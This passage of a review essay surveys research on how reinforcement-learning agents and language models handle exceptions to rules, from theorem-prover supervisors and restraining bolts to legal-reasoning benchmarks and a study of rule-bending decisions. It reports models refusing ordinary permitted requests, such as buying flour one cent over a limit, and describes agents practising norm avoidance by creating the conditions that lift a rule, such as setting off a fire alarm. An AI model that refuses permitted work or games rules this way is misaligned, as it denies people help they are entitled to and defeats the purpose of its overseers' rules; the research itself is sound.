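Deane and Ray present this as a way to learn exceptions, but the road rule still applies to the detour, and the agent is still penalized for breaking it. The agent has learned that this violation is worth the penalty, which is different from learning that it has permission. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for leaving the road and 5 for hitting the pothole. The car takes the detour because it carries the smaller penalty, whereas a car with permission to leave the road would receive no penalty.

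The car may follow the same path either way, but the difference still matters. If another rule required the car to report every breach of the road rule, it would have to report the detour. The car might also cut across the grass on an ordinary day if this saved time worth more than 1 point. The designer could prevent that by making both penalties much larger, but would have to know the most a short cut could be worth.

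The penalties also depend on the order in which the system learns its rules. If it had learned about potholes before it learned about staying on the road, the road rule would have carried the larger penalty, and the car might have driven into the hole to avoid leaving the road.

Symplex might be able to learn a real exception with human help. Deane and Ray suggest that someone could reject "stay on the road" when ACUITY first proposes it, and direct the search towards rules that mention potholes. ACUITY could then produce a rule that leaving the road is invalid unless there is a pothole ahead, which has the same form as the VIP rule. They do not report trying this. Their publication is a three-page extended abstract with one simulated case study, which shows that the loop can produce sensible rules but not how reliably it does so. It gives no success rates or measured comparisons with other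 methods.

### A theorem prover that filters actions

If the hospital already has written rules, an agent only has to obey them. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues place a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic between a trained agent and its actions. At each step, their "normative supervisor" translates the agent's situation into logical facts, derives which available actions the norms forbid, and removes them. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor scores each one by how many norms it would comply with and how many it would violate, and allows the best.

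They tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts vulnerable, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. Since the agent can only move or stop, further rules define when a move counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a vulnerable ghost is within one square of where the player would land.

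A "vegetarian" version protects only the blue ghost, which in effect makes an exception for the orange one. The table shows results for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts, with 100 games per row.

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
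| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The agent almost never ate a blue ghost under the vegetarian rule, and it ate about as many orange ghosts as it did with no rules. It used the same learned policy throughout, so changing the rules required no retraining. This is good evidence that a learning agent can obey an exception that someone else has written. However, Neufeld and colleagues wrote the exception by narrowing the ban, not by adding a permission that overrides it, so the games did not test the ranking of rules that defeasible logic relies on.

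The supervisor writes a report whenever the agent violates a norm. Some reports described the agent eating a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet vulnerable when the supervisor checked the move, so the rule did not apply. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to doing wrong without being able to recognise it as wrong. A person in that position would have an excuse, but the supervisor cannot represent excuses. The researchers instead added a rule that keeps the agent away from four dangerous spots in the maze. No blue ghosts died in the next 100 games, but only about one had died in the previous 100, so the drop is little evidence that the new rule helped.

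### Training an agent to expect the rules

An agent that learns without norms cannot plan for them. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road. The supervisor stops it at the entrance. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally, when a different route would have avoided both.

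The remedy is to use the theorem prover during training. The agent receives a penalty for each action that violates a norm, and learns to predict future penalties separately from its ordinary rewards. It narrows its options to those with the lowest expected penalties, then chooses the most rewarding of them. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the agent never weighs penalties against rewards.

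A fixed penalty causes trouble when the agent cannot avoid a violation. Neufeld tested this with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore and takes them to market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it must surrender its goods. The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area. Since it was already in violation, it faced the same penalty whether it fought the bandits or surrendered, so it fought and kept its goods.

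Neufeld's solution is to count violations as well. Fighting in a dangerous area breaks two norms, while surrendering there breaks only one, so the merchant learned to surrender, as a contrary-to-duty obligation required. On another map, it entered a dangerous area that it could have avoided, because the other route went through two other dangerous areas.

Counting violations doesn't help when one norm matters more than another. Suppose a hospital robot must stay out of the medicine room but must also help in an emergency. If a patient collapses inside, the robot violates one norm by going in and the other by staying out. Since the counts are equal, its choice may depend on which action earns more reward. Neufeld acknowledges that the method cannot yet handle such dilemmas and suggests giving violations different weights. If the hospital instead writes the emergency as a permission that overrides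 the ban, only the duty to help remains, and the robot goes in. How the hospital classifies an emergency can therefore change both what the robot does and whether it owes a report afterwards.

Running a theorem prover at every step also takes time. Neufeld avoids this by calculating in advance how many norms each action would violate under every combination of relevant facts. In the merchant game, this calculation took 484 milliseconds and reduced the time for 3,000 rounds of training from about 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. But each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so rules that mention 30 facts would have more than a billion. Once the norms are part of the training, correcting a mistake in them requires retraining the agent.

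### Exceptions as cancelled penalties

Restraining bolts, named after the device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*, are another way to build written rules into training. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the original version in 2019. It gives an agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a formula in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that rewarding compliance can fail for conditional norms. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut it" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect rewards by wasting time. In one small example, the reward had to be more than 103 points per step to stop a merchant agent from cutting wood, but less than 60 to stop it from lingering in a dangerous area until the game ended, so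 no reward worked.

Their "normative restraining bolts" instead punish violations, and represent an exception as a reward that cancels the punishment. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood, but gained 100 back if it was carrying none. After 5,000 rounds of training, the merchant cut wood exactly once. Unlike the car in Symplex, it had no net penalty for using the exception.

This comes close to permission, but the ban is still there, and problems arise when several exceptions apply at once. Suppose we translate the medicine-room rules so that an agent loses 100 points for entering, gets 100 back if it is a nurse, gets 100 back if there is an emergency, and loses another 100 if it is an infectious nurse.

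| Facts about the person | Verdict in the defeasible logic | Total for entering |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ban | −100 |
| Nurse | Permission | 0 |
| Nurse, infectious | Ban | −100 |
| Nurse, emergency | Permission | +100 |
| Nurse, infectious, emergency | No verdict | 0 |

A healthy nurse now earns 100 points for entering in an emergency, whether or not she helps anyone. The designer could limit the emergency exception to people who aren't nurses, but would have to check every pair of exceptions for similar overlaps. In the defeasible logic, two permissions can override the same ban without this problem. The infectious nurse's total of 0 also settles a case that the logic left to the hospital.

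### Ranking the norms

Designers had to find the size of each punishment by trial and error, and retrain the agent whenever the norms changed. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, address both problems with "ordered" bolts. Their method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns several goals separately, and treats each norm as one goal. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates how large each punishment must be to enforce the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues prove that when the norms do not conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm minimizes the expected number of violations of each, with later violations counting for less.

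AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), which the researchers wrote themselves, describes a test in which the merchant must avoid dangerous areas but must also reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranks higher. The merchant enters one dangerous area because it would otherwise be stuck. It then avoids a second, although it could have collected more goods by going through.

This ranking resembles the superiority relation in defeasible logic, where a rule that loses to a stronger permission imposes no obligation in that case. But the merchant still violates the norm against dangerous areas, and the ranking only makes this the better norm to violate. The ranking therefore represents a justification, while a cancelled punishment is closer to an exception.

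The designer can also switch off a norm without retraining by setting its weight to zero. This works as long as the agent has already learned to predict violations of that norm, so a new norm still requires training. A weight of zero removes the norm from every situation, so it suits a norm that has lapsed but not an exception.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that under strict ranking, an agent in a risky environment may ignore its task and all its other norms to reduce slightly the chance of breaking the most important one. A guard whose highest duty was to keep thieves out would never open the door to anyone. They propose letting a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, and they test different values to find suitable punishments. This seems more sensible, but it brings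 back some of the trade-offs that strict ranking was meant to prevent.

Their version also uses neural networks, because the earlier bolts stored a value for every combination of situation and action and so worked only in small worlds. It still relies on a separate system to determine which facts hold. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that image recognition software could do this by identifying objects.

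### Agents that create their own exceptions

The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines learned exceptions with a supervised agent. In its system, π-NoCCHIO, advisors representing different stakeholders weigh arguments to judge which norms apply. One reason can defeat a norm, and a second reason can defeat the first and reinstate the norm. For example, being a nurse defeats the ban on entering the medicine room, but being infectious reinstates it.

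Writing down all such reasons by hand is hard, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from past decisions. This provides a way to acquire exceptions, which the supervisor and the bolts lacked. But the algorithm is unlikely to find a reason that has never affected a decision.

Alcaraz also identifies norm avoidance. An agent that has learned what conditions defeat a norm may create those conditions on purpose, much as agents sometimes find unintended ways to earn rewards. An absolute ban would not leave this loophole. A robot that may enter the medicine room only in an emergency could set off the fire alarm. The merchant that may cut wood only when it carries none could throw its wood away and cut more, although the game discourages this by punishing it for unloading anywhere except the market.

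Creating one's own exception isn't always wrong. A visitor who asks a nurse to invite him in also creates one, and the hospital presumably wants visitors to ask. Alcaraz's experiments vary several features that could help separate these cases, including whether the agent itself defeats the norm, whether it could have reached its goal in full compliance, and whether it had another goal that would have defeated the norm anyway. The last seems especially important. Someone who sets off the alarm to get at the drugs avoids the norm in a way that someone who sets it off because there is a fire, and then goes in to help, does not.

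### Cases that no rule mentions

Sometimes the rules do not cover an act. If no rule forbids a hospital robot to photograph patients' prescriptions, the supervisor leaves that action available and the bolts don't penalize it, so the robot will do it whenever it brings enough reward. Symplex is more restrictive during training, because it marks an attractive action as invalid if the experts never took it. This could usefully ban photographs, but it could also ban harmless actions that the experts had no reason to take.

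In other cases, a ban covers an act because nobody wrote an exception for it. Suppose the robot sees a toddler alone in the medicine room. Its reward depends partly on keeping people safe, but its rules don't mention lost children. Staying out violates no rule, so the supervisor removes "enter" from the robot's options. Norm-guided training and the ordered bolts also put compliance ahead of reward, so the robot stays outside however much danger the child is in.

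Under Symplex or the unordered bolts, the robot enters if the reward for protecting the child exceeds the penalty for entering. This is the right result, but it depends on the designer valuing the child's safety highly enough and on the robot recognising the danger. Any other reward of the same size would also make the robot enter, so a penalty that allows entry in an unforeseen emergency can also allow it for a bad reason.

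Inductive logic programming and Alcaraz's algorithm could add the missing exception later, if someone supplied a correct verdict on the case and the vocabulary included children. But someone has to notice the mistake first. The supervisor's reports helped reveal the danger spots in Pac-Man's maze because the player had broken a rule there. A robot that stays outside while a toddler swallows pills has broken no rule, so the supervisor writes no report. To find missing exceptions, the hospital would also need to record each time the supervisor removed the robot's highest-rated action, and staff would have to review the cases with the highest stakes.

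## Can language models apply exceptions that are written down?

A language model can read a hospital's rules in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate them into logic or attach penalties to them first. Staff could give the model all the rules, describe someone who wants to enter the medicine room, and ask whether she may. If they also have a formal version of the rules, they can check the model's answer against the one the logic gives.

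Suppose the person is a nurse, and the exception for nurses appears forty pages after the ban. The model could wrongly turn her away for any of three reasons:

- It did not find the exception.
- It found the exception but did not let it defeat the ban.
- It relied on what it expected the rules to be, or on an answer it had already given, instead of on the text.

Better search would help a model that overlooks the exception, but not one that has read the exception and still applies the ban.

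### Problems about tax, baggage and eviction

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about American federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each comes with the rules and facts needed to answer it.

In one tax problem, Alice's husband died in February 2016, and she still keeps a home for their son. The model must work out her tax for 2017. The reference solution treats a person as single unless it can prove that she is married, a surviving spouse or the head of a household. This is the same kind of "not" that exempted penguins from the rule that birds fly. Alice counts as a surviving spouse because her husband died within the last two years, she has not remarried, and she keeps a home for a dependent child. She therefore pays at the rates for married couples and owes $68,844, including a tax on wages she paid to farm workers.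 A model that overlooks the rule for surviving spouses will use the wrong rates.

The models either answered directly from the rules or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, so that a solver could derive the answer. In some of the Prolog runs, the models first received worked examples.

Dou and colleagues focused on 251 hard problems. To select these, they had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every problem, and marked a problem as potentially hard if any program failed. People then removed the ambiguous problems. The table gives the best score among eleven models on each hard set.

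| Hard set | Problems | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 45.8 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 47.0 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 95.5 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Yes/no questions about tax | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law | 78 | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

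The first two rows show the percentage of answers that were correct to within a dollar. The other rows show macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50 if the answers were evenly split.

These scores are low partly because the researchers chose problems that models had failed. They are also imprecise. For example, o3's score of 44.4% on tax owed has a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 60%.

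Models that answered the housing questions directly did much worse than guessing, with GPT-5.2 scoring 17.4. The answer key may partly explain this. In one published example, the question is whether municipal courts in Michigan are the first to hear eviction cases. The supplied law gives these courts jurisdiction over evictions, but names them as the proper place to start a case only where no district court operates. The official answer is "yes", but a careful reader could answer "no", since the municipal court seems to be the exception.

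### Finding the exception

Dou and colleagues took the hard problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt and compared the models' programs with the reference solutions. In housing law, more than 93% of the errors came from using the wrong statute or subsection. The same mistake accounted for 77% of errors in immigration appeals when the models saw no worked examples. In the calculations of tax owed, the models more often chose the right rule but recorded facts wrongly, such as someone's filing status.

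These categories do not separate missed exceptions from other mistakes. Overlooking the rule for surviving spouses, for example, could count as choosing the wrong rule or as recording the wrong status. But the housing results suggest that models often fail before they have to determine which rule defeats which.

A model can also find an exception that isn't there. In one immigration case, someone who had posted a bond promising to produce a foreign national when the authorities asked failed to do so, then argued that a notice for the immigration hearing was defective because it gave no time or place. Under the reference solution, this is not a defence to breaking the promise, so the right answer is to dismiss the appeal.

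Statutes often put an exception or a definition far from the rule it qualifies. In *DAR*, a follow-up from June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues therefore stored the statute in a file instead of putting all of it in the prompt. The model could search the file, read the parts it needed, and run calculations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Terminus-KIRA, a program that gives the model these tools and prompts it to check its work.

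| Model | Tax owed, statute in prompt | Tax owed, looked up | Baggage, rules in prompt | Baggage, looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3 | 60.0 | 2.5 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 1.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on tax owed, from 36% to 54%. Dou and colleagues conclude that looking up the rules helps the strongest models, while weaker ones spend more effort on the same wrong answers. The two smaller Qwen models fit this account, but Qwen3.5-397B fits it less well, since it had the highest tax score in the table but got every baggage problem wrong.

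Some failures had little to do with understanding rules. Under Terminus-KIRA, the openly available models ran out of time in a quarter of their attempts, and these timeouts counted as wrong answers. The smallest Qwen model's score on yes/no tax questions rose from 74.0 to 82.9, so it may have found the relevant rules more easily but had trouble finishing the calculations.

The starting scores also differ between the two studies. GPT-5.1 answered 28.4% of the hard baggage problems correctly in the first study and 86.3% in the second, although both gave it the rules in the prompt. This 58-point difference is larger than any gain in the table, so the set-up evidently matters a lot. Neither set of scores alone is a sound basis for choosing a model for the hospital door.

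### Letting the exception win

Very short problems help test whether a model lets an exception defeat a rule, because the exception is hard to miss. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that generates such problems as conversations. A conversation might state that tools are generally made of titanium and that the Zibber is a tool. The model should answer "yes" when asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It is then told that the Zibber is an exception to the rule and asked again.

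The names are invented, so a model cannot rely on knowledge of real objects. A formal procedure determines the correct answer after each new fact. It lets more specific information defeat more general information, and returns "unknown" when two conflicting arguments are equally specific. In some conversations, the model must also classify the new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

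Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models on 900 conversations. After GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" about a default rule, it was right about 97% of the time when the next fact supported that answer, but only 3.5% of the time when the next fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but revised its answer correctly for only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

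This comparison calls for caution because learning that the Zibber is an exception does not show that it is made of something else, so "unknown" would be a reasonable answer. Sadhu and colleagues describe models that kept answering "yes", but "unknown" also counts as wrong in the accuracy scores wherever the answer key requires "no".

Second, the order of the questions matters. The models were normally asked whether the conclusion held before they were asked how the new fact affected it. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order, the share of defeating facts that Gemma-4-31B labelled correctly fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's share fell from 80% to 41%. A model's apparent ability to recognize that an exception applies may therefore depend on the question it has just answered.

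The problem was also small in some cases. Gemma-4-31B was only nine percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones. GPT-5-mini was almost equally accurate on both when the conversation concerned properties inherited through a hierarchy, such as those hammers inherit from tools.

These conversations reveal facts one at a time, so a model might fail because it keeps its earlier answer or because it cannot work out which arguments defeat others. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations because most of its problems give the model all the facts at once. Its 1,440 generated problems use a formal system for building arguments from premises and rules. An argument can attack another by supporting the opposite conclusion or by showing that one of the other's rules does not apply, as an exception does. Stated preferences help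 determine which attacks succeed.

In a hospital version of one task, the model would read the medicine-room rules and the fact that an infectious nurse is at the door during an emergency, then give the status of each claim. It should answer that "she may enter" is undecided, as it was under the hand-ranked rules. In other tasks, the model has to identify why an argument failed, predict what a new fact would change, or add rules that produce a requested result.

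Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the best scores for some of them, counting an answer as correct only if every part of it was right:

| Model | Problems solved completely |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5% of the problems that asked why an argument failed, although its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100. On problems about the status of claims, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 with partial credit but solved only 35.8% completely. Models made more mistakes on undecided claims and on claims that needed a long chain of reasoning. A high score with partial credit may not be enough for the hospital, because if one claim in ten is wrong, it could easily be the one about the infectious nurse.

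Many models also did worse on problems that required them to take the weak parts of an argument into account. Suppose a visitor wants to go in because an unreliable witness says that a patient has collapsed. His argument begins with the doubtful report and ends with the well-established rule that anyone may enter in an emergency. Under the "last-link" principle, only the strength of that final rule matters, while under the "weakest-link" principle the doubtful report counts too. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link problems, but the two sets contained different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole gap.

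Even a small model can apply written exceptions when they are short and explicit. Deveci and colleagues also tried one, Qwen3.5-4B, on older tests written in ordinary language. It scored 92.8% on BoardgameQA, where preferences settle contradictions between sources, and 94.1% on LogicNMR, which uses default rules with explicit exceptions. But on Belief-R, which tests whether a model revises a conclusion when new evidence arrives, it almost never did.

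Training on the formal problems raised the same model's success on new ones from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved constructing rules and arguments, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, while success at analysing existing arguments rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The model still almost never revised its conclusions on Belief-R, and it got slightly worse at some ordinary-language questions about exceptions and priorities.

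### When content gets in the way

People and models already have views about what real rules allow, a difficulty that the invented words in the Zibber problems remove. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such views affect logical judgments. They gave five models from 2024 a statement about what someone must or may do, and asked whether another statement followed from it. Some statements fitted common sense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), some went against it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used nonsense words.

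The logical forms were the same in each group, so a model that used only the form should have done equally well on all of them. Without worked examples, GPT-4o correctly solved 94.0% of the sensible problems, 87.3% of the nonsense problems and 72.3% of the problems that went against common sense. Most of the other models also did best on the sensible problems, but Phi-4 did best on those that went against common sense.

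The most common errors included refusing to infer that an obligatory action is permitted. In one problem, GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". The answer key counts this as a mistake because the researchers intended "can choose" to mean only that the action is permitted. But the phrase normally suggests that you may also choose not to, so GPT-4o's answer seems reasonable.

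Another error, more relevant to exceptions, is to conclude from "first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" that Mia need not submit them. Another rule may require her to. GPT-4o had more trouble with arguments like this than with similar ones without "not". At the hospital, a model that made this error could decide that a nurse exempt from the ban on entry is also exempt from washing her hands.

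Ozeki and colleagues provide only indirect evidence that content can override a written exception, because they did not test exceptions. Their results still give some reason to worry about exceptions that look odd. For example, if a hospital let one supplier's driver into the medicine room but kept doctors out, a model could apply the more usual rule instead. A direct test would compare two exceptions of the same form, one with ordinary content and one with surprising content.

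The wording of a fact can mislead a model even when the fact has no effect on the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues gave models negative-sounding facts about conclusions that had already been defeated, so the new facts changed nothing. Llama-3.1-70B labeled 83.9% of these facts as weakening the conclusion. Its answers seem to have depended on words such as "not" rather than on whether the conclusion still had any support.

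### More reasoning and newer models

More reasoning can help with some of these failures, but the evidence varies with the task. When Dou and colleagues raised their models' reasoning effort on the hard problems about tax owed, accuracy did not consistently improve, and in some cases it fell. This may be because a model that uses the wrong rule or has recorded the facts wrongly still reaches the wrong amount when it reasons for longer.

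Extra reasoning helped more when the model already had a short list of rules and had to work out which took precedence. In the conversations about default rules, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones. With its thinking mode on, which lets it reason at length before answering, the gap fell below one point. Deveci and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 61.5% of the formal argument problems at low effort and 82.4% at high effort, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better at medium effort than at high.

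Scores have also risen quickly with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best score on the formal arguments was 34.5%, compared with 62.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Deveci and colleagues did not test any Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models. The low tax and housing scores come from models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, and newer models may score higher.

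### Leaving the logic to a solver

A hospital could avoid some mistakes by having the model translate the rules and a solver apply them. If the model writes the exception for nurses correctly, the solver will let it defeat the ban whenever it applies. But the solver can't restore an exception that the model left out.

This may partly explain why Prolog gave mixed results. It helped with baggage fees and housing law, but the best direct answers were better on immigration appeals and yes/no tax questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Prolog, because Dou and colleagues chose the hard problems by looking for programs that failed.

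Worked examples raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8% but lowered its score on tax owed from 44.4% to 15.2%. All the baggage problems use the same fee rules, so an example may show the model most of the program it needs. The tax problems also share a statute, but different parts of it apply depending on a person's circumstances.

Training did not remove this difference. Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on reference programs and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its baggage score, with worked examples, rose from 15.9% to 60.4%, but its score on tax owed stayed below 10%.

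Staff can at least inspect a program, check for the line about nurses, and add it if it is missing. They would need to do this even when the program runs without errors, because many of the models' programs did and still gave the wrong answer.

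## Do language models recognise exceptions that nobody wrote down?

If a model's program leaves out the nurses, staff can find the gap by comparing the program with the hospital's rules. That check won't find an exception missing from the rules themselves, such as one for the father whose toddler had wandered into the medicine room. A language model might still judge his case correctly from what it has learned about toddlers and pills.

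A model could get this case right by judging that the father did nothing wrong by going in, by predicting that most people would say so, or, if it controlled the lock, by opening the door. It may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might predict people's answers correctly but give a different answer itself, or agree that the father should go in but keep the door locked. Most experiments test only one of these abilities, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

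### Predicting what people will say

*When to Make Exceptions*, the 2022 study that included the customer with the rotten apple, was also an early test of how well language models predict whether people would allow someone to break a rule, for example by cutting in line or interfering with another person's property. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) reports that the models did little better than chance and often gave the same prediction for every case. Prompting a model to reason in steps improved its predictions, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

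Researchers then began to collect exceptions in large numbers. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) describes NormBank, a 2023 dataset that stores each norm with the social roles, settings and other features it depends on. Other datasets from that year collected circumstances that make an everyday act more or less acceptable, and NormLens contains questions about acts in situations shown in photographs. A model trained on such data has more exceptions to draw on, but they are still exceptions that somebody thought to collect.

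High agreement with people can also be misleading. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely matched people's. The researchers then made small wording changes that reversed the moral meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while the models mostly rated the two campaigns as equally moral. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, but the mistake matters for exceptions because they often depend on a single word, such as the "not" in "the nurse did not invite him in".

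Tests that set a rule's wording against its purpose have a similar difficulty. If a house bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes earlier work in which models' judgments of cases like this correlated very highly with people's. However, the cases were on the open web before the models' training ended, so the models could have been repeating familiar answers. A single model's answers also varied less than those of a group of people, which makes it harder to use them to predict how many people will approve.

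### A cent over the limit

DiSorbo and colleagues tested decisions instead of predictions. They wrote ten scenarios in which someone must apply a rule to a request that breaks it. Each scenario had six versions, which usually differed in how far the request went beyond the rule. In one scenario, a friend baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour and not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version, and you must decide whether to buy it.

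The researchers showed 303 people in the United States one randomly chosen version of each of the ten scenarios, so about 50 people judged each version. These are some of the results.

| Rule | Request | People who allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for the flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted on the pavement ahead | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | The family's income is $151 | 79.1% |
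| Accept returned shirts only in their original condition | The shirt was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

DiSorbo and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025. The models mostly refused, even when the flour cost one cent too much. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. People became more lenient as the breach became smaller, while the models refused at nearly the same rate whatever its size. OpenAI's o1 refused to take back the torn shirt on the grounds that it was not in its original condition.

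Asking for a different kind of moral reasoning changed the explanations more than the decisions. When prompted to judge by consequences, GPT-4o declined to buy the flour for $10.01 because the friend might be upset that it had ignored the limit. When prompted to reason about virtues, it declined because buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity. Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly, reducing the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

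Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. Where possible, they set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. About 40% of people refused to deliver the pizza to the customer 10.01 miles away, so a model that always delivered it would agree with the majority and still be about 40 points from the human rate. The average gap therefore reflects how uniform the models' answers were as well as how strict they were. The flour case is clearer, because 92.3% of people agreed and most of the models' answers were on the other side.

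A "yes" in this study can also mean different things. A friend who says "not more than $10" probably never meant to rule out $10.01, so buying the flour looks like an exception too obvious to state. A driver who runs a red light to help someone has a justification. The counsellor who gives food stamps to a family one dollar over the limit may just be generous with a rule he has no authority to change, with neither an implied exception nor a justification. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the policy more closely than the members of the public they recruited, and that strictness may be better where an exception would have serious legal consequences.

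### Training on people's answers

DiSorbo and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, with the participants' decisions as examples. Some models learned from "yes" or "no" alone, and others from the answer followed by the participant's explanation, such as "They received damaged goods." The table shows the average gap between the refusal rates of models and people, in percentage points.

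| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide and not only what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, but the Gemini results don't, since training on yes-or-no answers worked slightly better than training on explanations. The GPT-4o comparison is uneven, though. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the researchers could use 303 yes-or-no answers for each of four scenarios, but only 50 explanations for each of five (those four and the flour scenario). It is impressive that 50 explanations did better than 303 bare answers, but a comparison on the same scenarios would be more convincing.

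The last row matters most for exceptions that nobody has listed. A GPT-4o model that had seen only people's explanations about flour also made more humanlike decisions about pizza deliveries and late essays. Gemini's gap was smaller on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on, which is odd. This may be because the result for new scenarios combines several fine-tuned models, so some of their errors cancel out.

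The models had learned something about which breaches people tolerate, beyond just saying "yes" more often. DiSorbo and colleagues checked this by shuffling the six versions, comparing a model's answers about one version with people's answers about another. The correct order matched people's answers better than the shuffled ones did, whereas shuffling would have made little difference if the training had only made the models more lenient.

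Two things limit what this result suggests about the hospital case. The fine-tuned models ran at the default temperature, which lets answers vary, and that variation may explain some of their improvement in matching a divided public. At zero temperature, they usually gave the same answer every time, though they were still far more lenient than models without fine-tuning. The new scenarios also resembled the old ones, since in nearly all of them a rule sets a limit and someone with a sympathetic story falls on the wrong side of it. A model that has learned to excuse a difference of a cent or half an hour has therefore not necessarily learned to notice that a toddler is in danger.

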